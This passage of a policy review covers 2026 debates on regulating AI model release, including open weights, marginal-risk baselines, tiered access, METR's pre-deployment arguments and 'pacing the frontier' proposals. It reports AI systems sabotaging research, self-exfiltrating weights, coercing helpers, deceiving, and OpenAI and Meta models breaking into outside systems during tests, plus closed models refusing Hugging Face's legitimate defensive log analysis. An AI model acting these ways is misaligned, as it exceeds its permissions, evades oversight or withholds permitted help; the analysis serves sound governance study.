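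*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyzes who gains most when a model's weights are published. A group without the model finds an adequate substitute at some rate λ, by stealing one, copying one through distillation or downloading a rival's. The chance that it still has none after *t* years is *e*^(−λ*t*), and publication helps only those who still have none. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for well-resourced attackers and 0.70 for defenders, such as software maintainers. After one year, a well-resourced attacker would have a 39 percent chance of still lacking a substitute and a defender a 50 percent chance. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing it helps defenders more. Casual attackers, who might never have found a substitute, gain the most.

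Commey then compares four policies: keeping the model hosted, giving selected defenders an early copy before publishing, publishing with safeguards, and publishing with minimal restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publishing with safeguards came out best in 44 percent, early access for defenders in 31 percent, permanent hosting in 18 percent and minimally restricted publication in 7 percent. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend on the range of assumptions Commey used. Permanent hosting came out best in 8 percent of cases when the range was narrow and in 32 percent when it was wide. The exercise cannot settle which policy is best, but it weakens the argument that irreversibility alone settles the question.

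A delay of a few months can still be useful if defenders work quickly. In Commey's model, at the baseline rates, a selected defender has about a 70 percent chance of finishing deployment of protection within a one-year window and before an attacker finds a substitute. That chance drops to 11 percent if attackers find substitutes eight times as fast as defenders deploy protection. A regulator that imposes a waiting period without checking how defenders use it may gain little.

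A developer whose model is better than any open-weight model cannot justify releasing the weights by saying that people can already download an equal one. It can only predict that an equal one will appear, and its competitors can likewise predict that this developer will release its model.

#### If delay does lasting damage

Waiting can also do irreversible harm. In the OECD chapter's example, a government that waits for better climate science avoids spending money it cannot recover, but the planet may warm in the meantime, perhaps irreversibly. For open weights, Hedlin worries that the United States will cede the worldwide ecosystem of open models to China. Habits and software built around one country's models could be hard to change later. Commey adds that a hosted system can also suffer large one-time losses, for example if someone breaks into the provider, a government captures it, or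 the service fails for everyone at once.

Even fairly modest losses from waiting matter. In the example with *p* = 0.05 and *H* = 100, a one-time loss of 4 lowers the required benefit from about 9.5 to 5.7. A loss of 4.75 lowers it to 5, which removes the whole case for extra caution. Nobody knows these quantities nearly that precisely for a real model. A release rule should have a deadline and state the question to be answered, because an open-ended delay keeps adding losses after people have stopped learning from it.

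### How acceptable releases add up

Careful decisions about individual releases can still add up to a bad result. Developers often assess a new model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Once the model is published, it counts as an existing model, so the next developer compares its own model with a more dangerous baseline.

Suppose a rule permits any release that raises total risk by no more than 10 percent over its current level. If each release added the full 10 percent, risk would be 2.6 times its starting level after ten releases and 6.7 times after twenty, even if every developer obeyed the rule. Real releases will be less regular, and many add almost no risk, but the rule doesn't limit the total. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* therefore separates a fixed baseline, such as the technology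 of 2023, from one that includes the riskiest models already available. Measured against the second baseline, each model can look safe while total risk becomes unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that nobody may notice the increase.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six of the thirteen organizations with published frontier safety frameworks by October 2025 referred in them, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, let the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, provided the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a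 competitor had caused more deaths.

Total risk can rise even when a company only matches its competitors. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users. Criminals may be able to do more with two slightly different models than with either one alone. A company may also misjudge a competitor's safeguards, since it sees only what the competitor discloses. One careless release could lead several companies to relax their own safeguards at once.

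All this applies to hosted models, but publication makes it worse. A provider can withdraw a hosted model and so remove it from the baseline that new models are compared with, but a published model stays in that baseline permanently. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes basing open-weight release decisions on comparisons with earlier releases as a slippery slope.

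The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes the most intensive evaluation for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, standard tests for those that match them, and lighter checks for those well below. This saves effort on models that add little. But the best closed models keep improving, so a model that would have needed the most intensive evaluation one year could qualify for the lighter checks a year or two later with the same abilities. The framework acknowledges that a comparison at release cannot determine how much harm will follow. It gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, whose better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can get past the safeguards.

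A regulator could avoid the problem by holding the baseline fixed and capping the total, but this would be unfair to later developers. The first to publish would use up most of the allowance, and a later one might have to withhold a model no more dangerous than those already online. Blocking its release might also do little good, since people could already get a similar model. Blocking early releases would do the most to keep the total down, but the regulator would have the least evidence of harm then.

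### Release in tiers

Most supporters of a stricter release rule would still allow some models to be open. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access, in which a developer may open a model further as the evidence of its safety improves. Most models could stay freely downloadable, including many that are already public. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer could give the weights only to researchers whose credentials it had checked. Özcan and colleagues compare this to dbGaP and UK Biobank, which give approved researchers access to sensitive genetic and health data. Other people could work with the model in a sandbox without receiving the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

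Under the proposal, government safety institutes and outside specialists would help develop the thresholds and tests. A company can now publish a model that its competitor would consider too dangerous to release. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher on combined capability benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that those benchmarks do not measure weapons risk, so the comparison is better evidence of inconsistent standards than of a dangerous release.

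Toh and Jain propose a more detailed version with three tiers. Models for learning would be open to everyone. Models for research and development would require registration and closer checks as their abilities increased. Frontier models would be available only to vetted organizations, through hosted or similarly controlled access, with every use recorded. A regulator or safety institute would assess each model's abilities, how independently it can act, its intended field and the evidence of its safety. It would then assign the highest tier that any one of these warranted, so a developer could not get a powerful model into the lowest tier by calling it educational.

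Limited downloads are the weakest part of these schemes because someone who receives the weights can pass them on, and a single leak has the same effect as publication. MIRI cites Meta's first LLaMA model, whose weights leaked in 2023 after Meta had offered them to researchers who applied. Sandboxes avoid that risk, but researchers can do less in them, and somebody has to pay for the computing.

Toh and Jain also want to ban building or deploying any model above a set level of ability, whatever the conditions of access. A check just before publication cannot enforce the ban on building, because the developer has already built the model by then.

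## The case for controls that begin before release

A check at release also comes too late to prevent any harm that a model does beforehand. People who stress this want the law to apply earlier, when a company plans a training run, stores the finished weights or lets its own staff use the model. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, makes the general argument in a short essay from January 2025, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Its criticism covers some of its own earlier work.

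### Harm from a model nobody has released

Many companies' safety policies then focused on testing a model before the public could use it. METR compares this with crash tests for cars and clinical trials for medical devices. Such tests work well when the main danger is to the customer, since a car that never leaves the factory can't injure its driver. But a powerful AI model can harm outsiders while it is still on the developer's computers.

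Somebody might steal a model before its release, and a test scheduled for launch would come too late to prevent that. Employees might use the model for their own ends. The model might also pursue a goal that nobody intended. METR's examples are a model that sabotages AI research, copies its own weights to outside computers, or wins human helpers by persuasion or coercion. METR thinks some of this could begin during training. When a company announces a model only at release, people outside the company bear these risks without knowing about them.

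Theft becomes possible as soon as useful weights exist, and misuse by employees becomes possible once they can run the model. A rule that began with internal use would therefore not cover the theft of a stored model before then. The attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal OpenAI test, shows that harm before release is not just hypothetical. Still, METR's argument supports only adding controls. METR says testing before deployment is probably necessary, and its argument gives governments no reason to relax the check on publication.

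### Can a developer undo training?

In a footnote, METR describes training as "much less reversible" than internal use or public deployment. A company can end the risk from further use by ending hosted access or internal use, but when it stops a training run, the weights remain on disk, where somebody can steal them even if the company never runs the model again.

This conflicts less than it seems to with the case for a strict release rule, which treats training as the reversible step. The public deployment in METR's footnote is hosted access, which a company can withdraw. METR does not claim that training is harder to reverse than publishing the weights, and that claim would be wrong.

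A developer can also delete the weights, and once every copy is gone there is nothing left to steal. The footnote is therefore right only about a company that stops without deleting them. But companies have strong reasons to keep their models. A leading model is expensive to develop, and it can earn money for years or serve as the starting point for its successors. If a model has behaved dangerously, investigators will want to study it. A company that does decide to delete a model also has to find every backup and every copy saved during training.

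Suppose, for illustration, that thieves have a 5 percent chance each year of stealing a stored model's weights. Over five years the chance rises to about 23 percent, while a company that deletes the weights after one year keeps it at 5 percent. Publishing the weights makes them available to everyone on the first day. A thief may keep the copy private, which limits the number of people who can misuse it, but anyone able to rob a leading laboratory is probably more dangerous than the average downloader.

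The five-year figure also overstates the effect of theft, because thieves can soon download a similar model. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by seven months, the chance of theft during that lead is only about 3 percent. If a strict release rule delayed equally capable open-weight models, stolen weights would stay valuable for longer, so a government that restricts publication has more reason to require good security at companies that keep their weights private.

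Deleting a model's weights doesn't remove the knowledge of how to build it. METR lists "algorithmic secrets" alongside weights as things worth stealing. Someone who knew which methods worked could skip many of the trial runs and other work that Denain and Wu estimate cost developers far more than the final training run. Training one model therefore makes similar models cheaper to build.

### Models that help build their successors

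The newest argument for early controls concerns how a company uses a model before releasing it. If the model is good at AI research, the company can use it to build a stronger one, then use that one to build the next. People call this recursive self-improvement when the models do the work without human guidance. A release check might examine a model whose much more powerful successor is already running inside the company, and it would not cover a model that the company kept for research.

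METR tried to measure the effect at Anthropic and published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took more than eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use.

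METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up.

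At twice its old pace, the company could make what used to be a year's worth of progress during six months of internal use. A rule that applies only at release would take effect after that progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also reports that METR had not yet seen a bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the number. When METR included models from all developers, it found a speed-up of only 1.4. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Readers can't check much of the reasoning either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. (That is itself a sign of how much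 the knowledge behind a model is worth.)

People also disagree about what the speed-up means. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress, plausibly because of AI, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. The company told investors that it might meet this threshold imminently, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is skeptical of runaway self-improvement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but says the models might already have passed an early-warning threshold.

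Faster research becomes dangerous if safety work can't keep up, and METR's figure doesn't show that it can't. The models that speed up research can also look for security flaws and help test their successors. But a company under commercial pressure may use them mostly to make models more capable, and a rule that applies only at release can't change how the company divides their work between capabilities and safety.

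### What earlier controls would involve

METR's practical requests are modest. It wants companies to forecast what a planned model will be able to do and to avoid building one that their safeguards can't handle. At a minimum, METR says, they should test for dangerous abilities before large numbers of employees use the model. It also wants them to secure their existing weights before training more powerful models, and to monitor internal use for misconduct by people or the model.

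Companies would also have to disclose how they decide whether to train a larger model, what dangerous abilities their unreleased models have, and what they are doing about them. METR wants stronger protection for whistleblowers, since outsiders have few other ways to learn whether a company follows its policy. It accepts that revealing an unreleased model could make theft more likely, so a company might publish its rules and withhold technical details.

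Anthropic recently put security before scaling. It voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, mainly to secure weights and improve alignment, the fit between a model's behavior and what its developers intend (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic chose the length of the delay, and during it the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*). That number doesn't measure how serious the flaws were, but it's hard to see how a test of the finished model would have found them.

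### The proposals of 2026

Over the summer, people inside the companies began asking for more than voluntary delays. On July 28, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses. Their companies face a prisoner's dilemma, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors.

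In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei took up the idea of slowing AI development. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because of the attack on Hugging Face.

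Amodei followed this on November 30 with an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators based inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally. Auditors could stage cyberattacks to test how well a company protects its weights (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*).

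Under the plan, government could block an internal training run as well as a release. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls this close to a license to train, because an agency could stop a model that was too capable for its safeguards even if no harm was imminent. Amodei had earlier considered limiting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. He now prefers thresholds based on what a model can do, because a company can then proceed by making the model safer. The drawback is that an agency would often halt a run partway through, or forbid the next one based on a forecast.

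The speed limit would work through a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much stronger new model to make future models more capable. Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself as an experiment, and safety and security work is exempt. During the wait, researchers can presumably still use the previous model, so research slows but doesn't stop. If the new model would make research *r* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *w* days delays the next model by:

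*w* × (1 − 1/*r*)

The formula holds because the researchers spend *w* days on work that would have taken *w*/*r* days with the new model. If the new model makes research 25 percent faster, Anthropic lost about 3 days of progress to its 14-day wait, and would have lost 12 to 18 days to a wait of 60 to 90. If the new model doubles the pace, the losses rise to 7 days for the 14-day wait and 30 to 45 days for the longer one. So a wait delays research most when a model is a big step forward, which is also when people most need time to examine it.

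OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published a similar essay the same day. They want developers to show that safeguards are sufficient before crossing each successive capability threshold. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models in September. Parekh notes that they propose no waiting period and no government enforcement.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Their bill, which they summarize in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligent AI. Other advanced AI development would stop until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and review procedures in place. The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so the bill, unlike the plan Amodei outlines, deals directly with weights that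 already exist. People who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

The bill defines superintelligence very broadly, to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone can easily modify to do so. A court could plausibly apply those words to models already on sale. The modification clause also matters for open weights, because a developer would have to consider what other people could turn its model into by fine-tuning it. When the sponsors announced the bill on September 3, they had not released the full text, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) found it unclear how much support the bill would get.

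### Objections from both directions

Some critics think the plans are far too weak. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible thing is to stop the car. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes that six more generations of models might separate the start of self-improvement from critical capabilities. Six waits would total 84 days, and the actual delay would be shorter if researchers kept working with older models in the meantime.

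Amodei rejects a full stop as "infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects large benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Sanders and Casar would address the worry about other countries with international agreements and export controls, but a domestic pause could begin long before other governments agreed to anything.

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, objects that these rules would cover too many companies. In October he attacked an earlier draft bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, for treating models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He conceded that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier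 companies.

The objection to the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold has merit. On Denain and Wu's assumptions about chip speed and price, a training run of that size costs roughly $12 million to $56 million in computing, which a well-funded startup can afford. According to Parekh, the November plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. That would answer the objection if the law defined the frontier by model ability and kept the definition current, but startups would then be less certain about when the rules applied to them.

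Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval system. Amodei replies that the law should keep liability but that liability alone can't ensure safety (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Product liability is also poorly suited to harm from a model that the company has never sold.

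Supporters of a release-first approach can object more broadly that most training runs are trials or produce models that are never released, and few of those could hurt anyone. A regulator who judges runs in advance will stop many harmless projects, even with a fairly good forecast. Suppose 200 runs a year pass a threshold and two of them will produce a dangerous model. A forecast that catches 80 percent of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others would flag about 21 runs, of which at most two are dangerous. Tests on the finished models that caught 95 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the others would flag about six.

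These rates are invented, but harmless runs will outnumber dangerous ones under any broad threshold, and a forecast rests on less evidence than a test. This is a strong argument against requiring permission for every large run. It is much weaker against requiring a company to secure its weights or to test a model before employees use it widely, because neither duty depends on a correct prediction. A regulator could also use forecasts to choose which runs to watch, and stop a run only if tests during training revealed a danger that the company couldn't contain.

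## The case against singling out publication

Some people think regulation should depend little on whether a developer publishes its weights, though they disagree about what it should depend on instead. One proposal is to give every sufficiently capable model the same test. Another is to regulate the large companies that build such models, whatever they do with any particular one. Many open-source developers would rather leave publication unrestricted, or nearly so, and hold people responsible for what they do with a model.

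### One test for open and closed models

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to go through mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He favors this shared requirement even though Anthropic has never published a model's weights and he often warns that published weights can't be recalled. When critics accused the company in July 2026 of wanting to ban open-weight models, he replied in a statement for Anthropic that it had never advocated a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also welcomed industry proposals that would exempt weaker models developed by startups and universities.

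Amodei concedes that open weights may carry a higher risk than closed ones because the developer loses control of them, but he doesn't want lawmakers to decide in advance how much this matters. He thinks testing should show whether a given open-weight model is more dangerous and whether its developer can reduce the danger, and he points to early research on modular training that might help.

Amodei ranks misuse by the public second, behind the risk that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or repression. He suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. A release rule would not apply to such a model, because nobody would release it, and Amodei's own test would not cover it either. For secret models, he relies on keeping advanced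 chips out of China and stopping large-scale distillation, both of which limit what a country can train.

In the United States, an equal test would mean stricter treatment of open weights than they get now, because the voluntary framework of August covers only closed models. Free Systems' *Self-Regulation Meets the Open-Weight Problem* describes how odd this looked in July. Anthropic and OpenAI had just jumped through government hurdles to release their models, and then Kimi K3 arrived with nearly the coding ability of Fable and no hurdles at all. (The British and American tests later put K3 well below the leading models in cyberattack ability, so it was probably less dangerous than it first seemed.)

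*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) illustrates why exempting open-weight models from government review makes little sense. During cybersecurity testing, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. Publication would exempt 1.2 from the review that 1.1 faced, although it would not make the new model less likely to break into a network.

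#### Why an equal test can give unequal results

The same test can still be much harder for open-weight developers to pass. Suppose testers send a model 1,000 requests for help with a biological weapon, and the law allows at most ten useful answers. The model refuses 950 of them. On the developer's servers, a separate filter catches 45 of the remaining 50 answers, so five get through and the hosted model passes. Someone who downloads the same weights can leave out the filter and fine-tune away the refusals. Nearly all 1,000 requests might then get an answer, so the published version would fail by a wide margin.

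A regulator could avoid this by measuring what the model can do with every safeguard removed, which would give both versions the same score. But a limit strict enough for the published version would also keep the hosted one off the market, even though its filter works. A looser limit that allowed the hosted version would also let anyone download a model with nothing to prevent misuse.

It seems more sensible to test each model in the form people will get it, including the changes they can easily make to it. Amodei appears to want something like this, since he expects testing to show whether an open-weight model's extra risk can be reduced. But for the most capable models, the result would be close to the strict release rule that MIRI and others propose. The main remaining dispute is whether closed models should also have to pass the tests.

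A regulator also has fewer options when an open model fails a test than when a hosted one does. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that a model's release should be "blocked or reversed" if the model falls short of high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A regulator can block or reverse a hosted model's release but can only block an open one's, so regulators have good reason to demand more certainty about the open model, even under a law that treats the two alike on paper.

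Some critics say testing open-weight models is pointless because people will strip out the safeguards afterward. MacCarthy replies that people can also defeat a closed model's safeguards, by fine-tuning it through the developer's service or by distilling it. They can, but a developer that sells fine-tuning can inspect the training data and close the customer's account, and distillation copies only part of a model's ability. MacCarthy argues more convincingly that a test means little unless the government can keep a failed model off the market. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* likewise proposes requiring all models, including Chinese ones, to pass safety assessments before they can be sold or used in the United States. Amodei goes further and thinks testing has to be global to work. He hopes China will cooperate at least on biological weapons, which threaten it too.

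### Regulating the company

Any law that applies to models has to define which models it covers, which is difficult. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, proposes applying the law to large developers instead. For example, it could cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

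Their main example of a failed definition is OpenAI's o1, which came out in September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed a bill based on a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering, so its performance improved as it used more computing per question. Many people had expected the next leap to come from a much larger training run instead. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and programming, and the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

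The computation is also hard to count. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, and lawmakers would have to decide whether to count that work and how to treat runs that fail and start again. If a model covered by the law produces a more efficient design, the next model could be stronger and still fall below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think these questions can be answered, but states would probably answer them differently, and companies would design their training runs around the answers.

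Some dangers arise from a company as a whole rather than from any single model. A company might guard its research secrets badly, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might own a highly capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model that has some, and the two could be more dangerous together than either is alone. A law that covers the company can address all of these risks. It can also require reports at regular intervals and before any major decision that might cause severe harm, which avoids disputes over when an updated model counts as a new one.

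Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. Regulators supervise a bank as a whole because a failure in its procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. They approve drugs one by one because a manufacturer can rarely make a drug riskier after shipping it. The bank comparison works well for hosted models, but a model whose weights are public is more like a drug, because the developer's later conduct no longer affects the copies. Unlike a drug, it can still become more dangerous through the work of outsiders whom the law doesn't cover.

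The spending threshold also leaves out developers that build capable models on small budgets. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs $12 million to $56 million. If that were the same share of a developer's research computing budget as final runs were at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, a developer that did one such run a year would spend between $50 million and $580 million on research computing. Even with salaries and other costs, it could publish a model above the EU's compute threshold and spend well under $1 billion. Distillation would make that even easier.

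Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate this problem. If models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, they write, regulating the biggest companies would still be necessary but might not be enough. They admit they have no very good answer to the remaining risk. They recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, because strict controls on who may possess or use such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement.

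They also take no position on how demanding the rules should be, which could range from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face. Their proposal doesn't really compete with a release rule, because a law that covers large developers could require them to report publication as a major decision or to get permission for it. Their proposal is best at covering theft, internal use and research secrets, the same problems that lead METR to want controls before release.

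### What people gain from open weights

Supporters of free publication usually start with its benefits. On July 24, 2026, as Washington debated what to do about K3, a group of companies including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft signed a letter that Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By August 3, more than 270 had signed. The signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own, and that the resulting competition lowers prices. Customers can keep their data to themselves, adapt a model to their needs and avoid being locked in to one supplier.

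Ben Brooks explains some of these benefits in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). Anyone with the weights can probe a model for hidden flaws before relying on it, such as a tendency to insert back doors into software. Specialists can retrain it for medicine or law, and by August 2025 developers had shared more than 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. A business that runs its own copy keeps its data on its own computers, so it doesn't have to trust a provider's promise of confidentiality. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* lists sensitive data, regulated professions and authorized security testing among the areas where running one's own copy matters.

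Two events last summer made the case more concrete. The government's June directive led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, and no customer had a copy to fall back on. The British government has since begun to assess how losing access to leading American models would harm the country, according to a Financial Times story described in Kahn (2026), *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*.

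After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack logs with commercial closed models, which refused for security reasons. It then turned to open models it could run itself, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* identifies the model as GLM-5.2 and reports that it reviewed more than 17,000 actions. The closed models' safeguards caused the refusals, and a developer could fix this by giving verified defenders fewer restrictions. But Hugging Face needed help that week and couldn't wait for a provider to change its policy.

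The letter's signatories acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that the original developer can't control or trace modified copies, but they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Amodei disputes this, especially for biology, where he fears that making a weapon could take far less time than developing a defense. Mowshowitz objects more narrowly in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that publication can at most give defenders a model equal to the attackers', whereas they need the better model first so that they can fix flaws before attackers find them.

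Most of the other benefits don't depend on publishing the very best models. A hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own machines needs a good open model, but last year's may be good enough. The signatories recommend saving frontier models for frontier problems and using smaller, specialized ones everywhere else. A release rule confined to the few most capable models would therefore preserve most of the benefits they praise. Brooks answers that if frontier models become essential, as their developers predict, people allowed only older ones will be at a growing disadvantage.

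Owning the weights also doesn't make a large model cheap to use. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* calls it a common misconception that open-weight models are free, since somebody has to pay for the computing. Most organizations that want a model as large as K3 will rent access from a hosting company, so their data will still leave their own systems. They can at least change hosts, which customers of a closed model can't do.

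### Concentrated power can be hard to reverse

The argument for a strict release rule depends heavily on the fact that nobody can recall published weights. Some defenders of open weights reply that restricting publication can also do permanent damage by leaving control of a powerful technology with a few companies and governments.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, made this argument early in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to proposals to license the development of advanced models. He reasons that a general-purpose model, like a computer, can always be put to harmful use, so the only way to guarantee safety is to restrict the public to a narrow, supervised service. The people inside the company keep the full model. They can fine-tune it, study its weights and use it to build a better one, so their advantage over everyone else grows.

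Rivals and criminals then have strong reasons to steal the weights or bribe someone for them, and ambitious people have reasons to seek jobs at the company or the licensing board. Howard expects the full technology to end up with whoever has the most money or the fewest scruples, and by then they may be too powerful for anyone to change the rules. He compares this to leaded gasoline, which stayed on sale for decades despite its known dangers because it was so profitable. Brooks calls the likely result "digital feudalism", with workers and small businesses renting essential tools from a handful of firms.

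The risk of lasting concentration of power is a serious objection to the economic argument for waiting. Even a modest one-time loss from delay can cancel the case for extra caution, and this loss could be far greater. The risk depends heavily on how long the restriction lasts. A three-month review of a single model is unlikely to entrench anybody, but an open-ended licensing system might.

The two kinds of irreversibility aren't quite alike. If a government restricts publication too much, it can repeal the rule and the developer can publish the weights the next day, but no rule can recall weights that have already been published. Howard fears that those who benefit from the restriction would prevent its repeal. That is a political prediction that could turn out either way, since bad rules do last but governments have also broken up monopolies.

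A right to publish doesn't ensure that companies will publish, either. Brooks himself complains that American companies were already keeping their best models closed in 2025. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models were weaker than the GPT-5 it launched two days later, and Meta had delayed its largest open model, though no law required either company to hold back. According to Kahn, Amodei thinks AI tends to concentrate economic power because training and running it takes so much computing, and that open weights solve only part of this problem. The letter also requests public help with computing for startups and researchers, which may do more for people worried about concentration than the absence of a release rule would.

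### Regulating what people do with a model

Howard would have the law mainly regulate how models are used. People who harm others with a model should be liable, and anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure should have to disclose this and, in some cases, pass an audit first. Governments should also protect the places where software can do physical damage, such as laboratories with machines that print DNA. Brooks adds to this list banks that can block suspicious payments and firms that sell the ingredients for weapons. The US government's complaint about Moonshot fits this approach, since Stout notes that it was about fraudulent accounts and smuggled chips rather than open weights as such.

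Howard argues that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model can't hurt anyone until somebody uses it. But developers use their models to test them, and OpenAI's models have since attacked Hugging Face during a test. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a tendency to deceive may arise during training, and that a customer could neither detect nor correct it. A law against misuse makes little sense if the danger is that the model will defraud its own user.

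They also doubt that regulating use is less burdensome. Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments whenever AI materially affected someone's access to things like jobs or loans. Read literally, it might have required a small business to write an assessment before advertising a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the post. A few frontier developers can afford compliance departments more easily than millions of their customers can.

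Punishment afterward is of limited use against mass-casualty attacks, because someone willing to start a pandemic won't worry about a lawsuit, and no defendant could pay for the damage. This is why some people who dislike release rules are still open to an exception.

In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert argues that developers should be allowed to publish by default, with each party answering for what it controls. Buytaert founded Drupal, open-source software for running websites. Under his proposal, responsibility would be divided four ways: developers would answer for testing and the decision to release, sites like Hugging Face for the origin and integrity of files, companies that build products for what the model may access, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this to road safety, where carmakers, drivers and bars each have their own duties.

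Buytaert accepts that a release could be the last moment at which anyone has meaningful control. He would let a government block one, open or closed, if it has clear evidence on two points:

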